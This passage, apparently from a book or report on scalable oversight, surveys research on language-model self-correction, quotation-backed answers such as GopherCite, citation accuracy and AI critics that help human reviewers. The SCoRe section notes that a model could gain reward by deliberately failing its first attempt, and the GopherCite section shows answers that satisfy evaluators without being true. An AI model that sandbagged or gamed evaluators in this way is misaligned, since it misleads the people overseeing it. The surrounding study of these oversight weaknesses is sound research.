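A model may make a mistake that it can later recognize because, according to Saunders and colleagues, recognizing an error can be easier than avoiding it. Recursive reward modeling relies on a version of the same assumption. In the Game of 24, for example, a player has to make 24 from four numbers. Finding (7 − 8/8) × 4 from 4, 7, 8 and 8 takes some searching, but checking it takes one short calculation. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, also gives the example of listing politicians born in New York, where a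 model can check the list one name at a time.

They consider these tasks exceptional. A model that has learned a wrong birthplace will probably repeat the mistake when it checks the list. Huang and colleagues add that a model's first answer should already be close to the best it can give. Asking the model to review that answer adds no information about the problem and may lead it to a worse answer.

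Some evidence from mathematics suggests that checking is easier. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports 12 prompts that together led GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model, to identify the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. But the prompts were chosen using those same proofs, and the count does not show how many valid proofs the prompts would lead the model to reject.

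False alarms matter because of a simple sum:

accuracy after revision = accuracy before + share of answers repaired − share of answers broken

Suppose a model corrects half of its wrong answers. If it starts at 50% accuracy, it gains 25 points from these corrections, and its overall accuracy rises unless it also changes at least half of its correct answers to wrong ones. If it starts at 95%, it gains only 2.5 points, and changing about 2.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones cancels the gain.

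### Revising summaries with critiques

Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model's summaries improved when it revised them, with or without a critique. They sampled several critiques and chose the one the model scored as most helpful. They used the revised summary only if the model scored it above the original.

Direct revision and revision from critiques both improved the larger models' summaries but had little or no effect on the smaller models'. When the researchers used every revision regardless of its score, the small models were exceptionally bad at revising from critiques. Even large models did better with critiques than with direct revision only when they had selected the critique from several samples.

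Because that selection takes computing power, the researchers compared it with using roughly the same amount to generate eight new summaries and keep the one the model scored highest. This worked about as well. Sampling eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked better, though the results were noisy. So critiques gave the model no clear advantage over trying again, but they have a use that resampling lacks, because a person can read and check them.

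### The negative results of 2023 and 2024

By 2023, several studies had reported large gains from asking models to review their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that some of these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers and could never make a correct answer wrong. They repeated the procedure with and without the key. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

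| Model and test | First answer | After revision, stopping when correct | After two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Guessing could produce much of the gain in the third column. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a model that learns its answer is wrong and guesses twice among the other four will find the right answer half the time. Guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

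Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all four cases. GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, but it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested the other models on only 200 questions per dataset, so some of those declines could be noise. Llama-2's fall from 62.0% to 36.5% in mathematics was too large to be noise.

Other gains from self-correction had come from poor instructions for the first answer. In one task, a model had to write text that included a list of given words. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues wrote clearer initial instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. They also compared debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote. With nine responses per problem, debate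 scored 83.0% in school mathematics and voting scored 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompting alone let models correct their own answers, except in unusual tasks like the list of politicians. Models revised well when they had reliable feedback, such as the results of running code. Their main difficulty was producing that feedback themselves. Fine-tuning also helped, but often required more than 100,000 training examples.

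*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues instead that self-correction works if the prompt doesn't bias the model and the temperature is zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. The study covered four models, concentrated on CommonSenseQA and gave no error bars. Huang and colleagues had already tested two models at zero temperature, telling them that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and accuracy still fell. An unbiased prompt and zero temperature therefore don't seem to be enough in general.

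### Training a model to correct itself

In the Google DeepMind study *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) clearly improved self-correction through training. They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of corrected answers, which barely helped. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. It also tended to repeat its first answer with little or no change.

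Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too. During training, a model can earn full reward by giving the best first answer it can and then leaving it alone, so it has no need to learn correction. The researchers' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a KL penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

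bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If α were 2, correcting a wrong answer would earn a bonus of 2, changing a correct answer to a wrong one would incur a penalty of 2, and leaving correctness unchanged would earn no bonus. By this formula alone, a model could gain by deliberately failing the first attempt. First attempts became more accurate, so this does not seem to have happened on a large scale. The table shows the results on competition mathematics.

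| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired (share of all problems) | Correct answers broken (share of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and correct answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer correct answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, although the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to fix. The original model may have lost accuracy partly because the review instruction suggested that there might be an error. In programming, SCoRe had a larger effect on fixes, raising them from 7.9% to 15.2% of tasks.

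SCoRe also did better than resampling. Taking a majority vote over 32 separate solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions and correcting each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

The training depended on answer keys and program tests, which the model had to work without afterwards. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their own solutions made their checking much more accurate, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions.

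### How reasoning models check their work

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, and often go back over it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight such models did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged. This checking took up 17–48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checks after the first answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five had failed because of formatting.

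These studies don't count mistakes that a model corrects before it reaches its first answer, so they probably understate how often reasoning models correct themselves. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary models on reasoning that contained different amounts of checking. The models trained on the most checking scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections.

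Agents that can run commands benefit more from checking their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n. Its first version failed to compile, and the error message showed where the proof went wrong. The agent rewrote that step, and the new version compiled.

Luo and colleagues studied agents built on ten models. They used language models to find when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the files as they stood then, and ran the official tests. This showed whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it.

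| Model | First complete solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Solutions correct among those passing the agent's own checks | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

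The agents checked their work almost every time, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But they missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. The two strongest models in the table detected a smaller share of their wrong solutions than the small Qwen model did, perhaps because their mistakes were subtler, but they were much better at repairing the mistakes they found.

Luo and colleagues then had a stronger model continue from a weaker model's first solution by checking and repairing it, and trained the weaker model on those continuations. This raised the score of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 46.4% to 63.3%, while training on solutions written entirely by the stronger model raised it only to 55.1%. As with SCoRe, practice on the model's own mistakes seems to have been important.

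### Identical errors, presented as the model's own or someone else's

A model might overlook an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because the error is in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. One example was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then calculated

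blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% when the error is in the model's own response, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that such models can recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, but Tsui's results suggest they often don't.

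Much of this blind spot comes from training. The data used to fine-tune ordinary assistants contains very few examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training, and fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had a blind spot close to zero.

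Tests with inserted errors exaggerate how much changing an error's presentation helps models catch it. Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize many of the rest, though another model could still catch some of those.

Models also judge their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models write fixes for software bugs and then rate them. When models rated their fixes in a new conversation, about 99% of comparisons gave a fix that passed the tests a higher rating than one that failed. The figure fell to 92% when they rated the fix later in the same conversation, and to 89% when they rated it in the same response. The inflated ratings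 were mostly for incorrect fixes. In a related test on insecure code, giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Checking an answer in a new conversation removes this effect, but the model still has the same knowledge. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. Each accepted its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors. The cause could be that a model has the same blind spots when checking as when answering, or that it favors a familiar style.

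Using a different model as the second reviewer may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the test items, found 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The records of the Claude reviews were also incomplete, and the paper excludes one set of doubtful origin.

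### What self-correction leaves for the evaluator

Self-correction gives an evaluator better answers to judge, but passing a self-check is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct 49% of the time, and those that passed its own checks were correct 64% of the time, so an evaluator who trusted the checks would have accepted a wrong solution in more than a third of those cases. Asking the same model for a critique may reveal few of the errors it has already missed.

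Revision can also hide useful information. An evaluator who sees only the final answer doesn't know which parts the model struggled with, or whether it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Showing the original answer and the critique as well lets the evaluator judge the change, but gives them more to read.

Developers would also still need evaluators to reward good corrections on tasks without an answer key or tests.

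## Quotations and sources as help for the evaluator

When a critic tells the evaluator what is wrong with an answer, the evaluator still has to decide whether the critic is right. An assistant can instead supply material for checking the answer, such as a passage from a reference work, and leave the judgment to the evaluator. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers a question and quotes a web page in support. The quotes were meant to spare evaluators from searching a whole page for the relevant sentence.

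### How GopherCite produces a quotation

GopherCite sends a question to Google Search and gives a 280-billion-parameter language model long extracts from the top results. The model writes an answer, a page title and a quotation from that page, separated by special markers. Once the model opens a quotation, the program restricts it to text that appears word for word in the retrieved pages. Even without this restriction, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief fine-tuning. The restriction was still a prototype, so during reinforcement learning the researchers also penalized misquotations, wrong titles and very short quotations.

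Many newer systems rely on instructions alone, with mixed results. In *VetScore* (2026), a test on veterinary questions, 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 42% of those from Mistral Small 4. A program can catch misquotations by searching the source for the quoted words.

GopherCite writes its answer first and then looks for text that fits it. Menick and colleagues do not try to ensure that the quotation reflects the model's reason for the answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study in which van Dort and Heuss examined the inner workings of a model that retrieves documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

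### What people judged and what the reward model learned

Evaluators saw two answers to each question, each with a quotation, and marked whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer is plausible if it is a reasonable, on-topic reply, and supported if its quotation is enough to convince the evaluator that the whole answer is true. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page containing that claim. The answer was supported but not plausible, because it didn't explain why. In another case, GopherCite gave an exact date for an event in a poem, but the lines it quoted contained no date, so the answer was plausible but not supported.

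Evaluators also chose the answer they preferred. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 27,400 of these comparisons and 5,800 artificial ones made from a fact-checking dataset. Some of the artificial comparisons paired the same answer with either a supporting quotation or random sentences, to train the model to check the evidence. It learned to predict both the preferred answer and whether an answer was plausible and supported. Like the evaluators, it received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not detect whether the next sentence contradicted the quotation.

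The researchers used the reward model to train GopherCite and to pick the best of many sampled answers. The table shows how often people judged the answer both plausible and supported. The margins of error are about six to eight points.

| System | 115 short factual questions | 121 requests for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
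| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 answers | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Answers and passages chosen by people | 83.5% | – |

The requests for explanations came from a Reddit forum, and the researchers kept only those whose top human answer included a link. Answers to these requests were probably easier to support with a source than answers to typical questions.

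GopherCite can also output "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its best answer falls below a threshold. When it answered 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose to about 90% for short questions and 80% for explanations. For every 100 short questions, the threshold removes about 13 of the 20 poor answers, but also about 17 of the 80 good ones.

### What an exact quotation guarantees

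An exact quotation guarantees that the words appear in the source. The source may still be wrong, the passage may be unrepresentative, and the answer may not follow from it.

Suppose someone asks whether `[[]] * n`, the faulty Python code from earlier sections, makes n separate lists. An assistant answers yes and quotes Python's documentation, which describes multiplying a list s by n as "equivalent to adding s to itself n times". The quotation is exact, the source is reliable and the statement is true, but the answer is false because the code repeats a single list. A note to the same entry in the documentation warns about this case. An evaluator who sees only the quotation could easily accept the answer, but would find the mistake by opening the page or testing the code.

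GopherCite made simpler errors of this kind. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave the company's slogan. Evaluators marked the answer as plausible and supported. The question came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. People judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to this set plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. Supplying quotations made answers easier to check but not noticeably more truthful. The original model, which gave no quotations, produced true and informative answers 21.2% of the time.

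Menick and colleagues explain that the task encourages such answers. If no web page states that Red Bull cannot make people grow wings, GopherCite has nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer. It did better on the myth that people use only a small part of their brains, because it could quote an article debunking that myth. Some true statements are hard to support with any short passage. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, for example, an assistant would have to list every president's occupations.

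A quotation can also mislead by leaving things out. A study may look convincing to an evaluator who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second agent look for quotations against the claim. They also suggest using recursive reward modeling or debate to help people judge whether a source is reliable, so evaluators who have evidence still need other kinds of assistance.

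### Passages compared with explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether people check facts better with source passages or with a model's explanation. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a dataset of claims that people had written to fool others.

One group received no help. Another received ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third received a short explanation, with a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs. The fourth group saw one explanation arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. The last group saw the paragraphs and a version of the single explanation that cited them.

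The verdict in the single explanations was right for 78% of the claims. The third and fourth columns of the table divide the claims by whether that verdict was right, even for groups that did not see it.

| Help provided | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
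| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for and against | – | 73% | 56% | – |
| Paragraphs and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who read explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read paragraphs, and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Many commented that explanations looked convincing, especially ones that quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

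The overall tie between explanations and paragraphs depends on how often the model is right. Compared with paragraphs, explanations raise accuracy by 8 points when they are right and lower it by 19 when they are wrong. If the accuracies in the third and fourth columns stayed the same, explanations would do better overall only if more than about 70% of them were right. This threshold is a rough estimate because each group had only 16 people.

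Showing people both the paragraphs and GPT-3.5's explanations did not solve the problem. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the paragraphs, though Si and colleagues did not establish that this difference was more than chance. Showing explanations for and against a claim reduced the harm from wrong verdicts, but it also removed much of the benefit of right ones.

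Some people caught the wrong explanations, most often because they contradicted themselves. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled it false, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York City.

The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate when some was missing. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) also found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that evidence without a verdict helped evaluators most when their AI fact-checker was unsure.

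### How often current citations support the claims

Recent models copy text well but are less reliable at choosing enough of it to support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes to 14 models. The models received sections of medical guidelines and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported every detail of each claim, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample.

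| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported by quotations or other text the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the shortfall came from details missing from the quotations. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote that a patient should be counseled about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation it gave covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting time. A clinician reading quickly might take the quotation as support for the whole sentence.

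The last column shows that the missing evidence was often in text the model had already read. Asking for quotations that covered every point improved most models' results, but a gap remained. The measurement is also strict. If partial support counted, the figure for Claude Opus 5 would be 97.7% instead of 37.1%. Even full support would show only that the claim agrees with the guideline, which could be out of date.

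A model that searches the open web must also find the right source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had models write research reports with links, then used a language model to check each claim against the linked page. For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Uncertain cases counted as failures. A reader who glances at the linked page would usually find the right topic and might not notice when the page doesn't support the specific claim.

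More searching made the citations less reliable. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine many.

The problem also appears in ordinary use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests on the companies' models. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. Some other claims were supported by another cited page or by a search result that the model had read but not cited. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of these sources,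 and these were also the least accurate. Only 1–2% of links were invented.

Scientific citations show a similar pattern. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three open models made to real biomedical papers. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Other tests give much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The tests differ in their questions and standards, so none gives a general rate.

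More accurate answers do not always come with better evidence. Oumi, an AI company, found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, were accurate about 90% of the time. According to The Decoder, accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Someone who checked those links carefully could not have fully confirmed the answers and might have rejected them.

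### Whether people open the sources

Most users don't check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. When participants checked citations that the researchers had assigned at random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

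Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, a task closer to an evaluator's. Even so, the students rarely used the references. They engaged most with ChatGPT's, moving the cursor over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. They were still satisfied with most of the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references. The sample is very small, and the systems date from July 2025.

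People who already trust chatbots may be the least likely to check their answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), existing trust was the strongest predictor of whether someone verified an answer. Knowing more about chatbots made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but did not make them check more often.

Developers can require paid evaluators to open sources, or can place the quotation beside the answer, as GopherCite does. The second option saves time but leaves out the surrounding text. When Menick and colleagues had people compare GopherCite's answers with Reddit users' answers, they told the evaluators not to visit the cited pages, so the evaluators could not have discovered that a passage was quoted out of context.

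## How much critics improve human error detection

A reviewer who finds a bug after reading a critique might have found it anyway, so researchers need a comparison group that works without a critic to measure what the critic adds. They also need known flaws to count how many each group misses. Finally, they need to check that the extra criticisms are true, because a critic can also lead reviewers to report flaws that don't exist.

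An evaluation should also test the critic alone on the same material, to show what the reviewers contribute. Suppose a set of programs contains 100 planted bugs, and reviewers find 30 unaided and 60 when they start from a critique. If the critic finds 60 by itself, the reviewers added nothing to the count, and their time was worthwhile only if they removed false alarms. If it finds 70 by itself, the reviewers rejected at least ten true reports.

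### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested whether their critic, which they had trained on contractors' comments, helped evaluators criticize summaries. For each question they used three summaries: one written by their model, one written honestly by a contractor, and one written by the same contractor with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Six evaluators who had not seen the passage before worked on each question. Each summary went to two of them, one working alone and one with the critic's help.

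The evaluators had to write as many different criticisms as they could, with no time limit. Those with help also saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. They could copy a critique with one click and then edit it.

Evaluators with help found about 50% more flaws. They took about as long per summary, or slightly longer because they had more to write. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but evaluators with help also found more major and critical flaws. On the model's own summaries, unaided evaluators found something to criticize 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, those figures were 78% and 4.9.

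Lower ratings could mean that evaluators had accepted false criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge the criticisms.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Evaluators with help wrote longer lists of criticisms, and about the same share of them were valid. They also found 18 percentage points more of the planted flaws. Each percentage in the first row has a standard error of five points, so the true difference is probably between about 4 and 32 points. Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws.

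The experiment did not test the critic alone. Most critiques in the assisted group came directly from the model, and evaluators edited only 15.3% of those they copied, so they may have contributed little beyond choosing among the model's critiques.

Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure how much assistance helped people compare answers, the judgment RLHF normally uses, but found that task harder to work with. Listing flaws is part of comparing two answers, and an evaluator can get better at it without changing which answer they prefer.

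### Code reviews with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues compared reviews by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone and by contractors working with CriticGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT received a review form that already contained its critique, and they could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. Other contractors then rated the reviews. These raters could see a description of the known bug but did not know where each review came from.

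Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, on both inserted and natural bugs, but their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its output.

With this filtering, teams of contractors and CriticGPT reported fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws than CriticGPT did alone, though more than people working alone. CriticGPT can also avoid false claims by writing shorter critiques, but then it misses more real bugs. The teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT at the same level of thoroughness, whatever its length setting. For example, suppose CriticGPT makes four complaints about a program and three are right. A contractor who deletes the false one raises precision from 75% to 100% without losing a bug. Shortening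 the critique to two complaints would lose at least one real bug, however well CriticGPT chose them.

### Another look at "flawless" answers

The contractors in that experiment knew they were looking for bugs. A different test used the ChatGPT answers from the first section, which an evaluator had already rated "flawless". Reviewers found a serious problem in 24% of the answers that the critic had flagged, while second evaluators without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. McAleese and colleagues used a version of CriticGPT without its search step, and most of the tasks did not involve code, although the critic had trained almost entirely on code.

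The critic's contribution depends on how many answers it flagged. If it flagged a quarter of them, people would have found problems in 6% of all answers, the same share as second evaluators found unaided, while reading only a quarter as many. If it flagged half, they would have found problems in 12%. The critic saves work in both cases, but it clearly uncovers more problems than another person would only in the second.

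Nobody had planted flaws in these answers, so the reviewer's agreement was the only evidence that a problem was real. A fairer comparison would give the flagged answers to two groups of reviewers and show the critique to only one group.

### Professional developers and GPT-4

A smaller experiment on code review gave a less favorable result. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. They inserted 48 problems into 12 short programs. Some were logic bugs, but most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The developers completed 24 reviews without help, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 after receiving a review that listed every inserted problem. The researchers told them that this last type of review was also generated automatically.

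| Review provided | Problems reported (average) | Inserted problems found (median) | Different lines commented on, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews made the developers' reports longer but did not help them find more of the inserted problems. GPT-4 missed, for instance, that a function converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Two outside developers rated the additional problems GPT-4 raised as less serious, on average, than the inserted ones.

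GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the inserted problems on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did unaided, and what they found had been independent of what GPT-4 found, the two together would have found about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). Some of the shortfall must come from problems that are easy for everyone to spot. But the developers also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and found few inserted problems that it had missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments.

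The experiment is too small to rule out a real benefit. According to the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review left the odds of finding a given problem almost exactly unchanged, but the 95% interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them. They also gave GPT-4 only a one-sentence prompt, whereas McAleese and colleagues trained their critic for the task.

Developers who received the complete review usually kept every inserted problem in their report, but they saved no time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Even with a critic that finds every problem, an evaluator may therefore need as much time as for an unaided review.

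### Trials since 2025

Critics have improved a great deal since these experiments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. Results fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved because the agents still miss many bugs, but they did not test whether a person working with an agent would catch the bugs it misses.

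Several newer trials do have people as subjects, but they measure other outcomes. The largest, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned about half of 44,831 peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, to receive comments from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system criticized the reviews rather than the papers. It asked reviewers to make vague objections specific and pointed out where a paper already answered a question. When one reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, the system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

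In a trial by Thakkar and colleagues, reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments from an AI assistant, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time, though all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. An assistant that helps people improve critiques is close to what a second level of recursive reward modeling would need. But this one was designed not to suggest new criticisms, so the trial could not show whether reviewers found more errors in the papers.

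Human reviewers could use help finding errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. The paper's own randomized trial, at the ICML 2026 conference, compared reviewers who could not use language models with reviewers who could use them to understand papers and polish their text. Scores, decisions and reviewers' confidence were nearly the same in both groups. The trial provides little evidence about critics because neither group was allowed to ask a model for criticisms, although 36.5% of survey respondents in the more permissive group admitted to some forbidden use.

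Trials in software companies have mostly measured time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes MetaMateCR, a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested code change. In a randomized trial, reviewers who saw the suggestions took longer because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the tool showed suggestions only to the code's author by default. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) focuses on trust instead.

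For mathematical proofs, the evidence consists of surveys and individual cases. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes a Google tool that checked papers before submission to STOC 2026, a theory of computing conference. More than 100 participants answered a survey, and 97% of those who agreed to have their feedback published called the tool helpful. One author said it had found a simple bug, overlooked for months, that made a proof entirely wrong. ICML then offered the tool to its own authors and provided feedback on about 4,500 papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 35.4% of theory authors in these pilots found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

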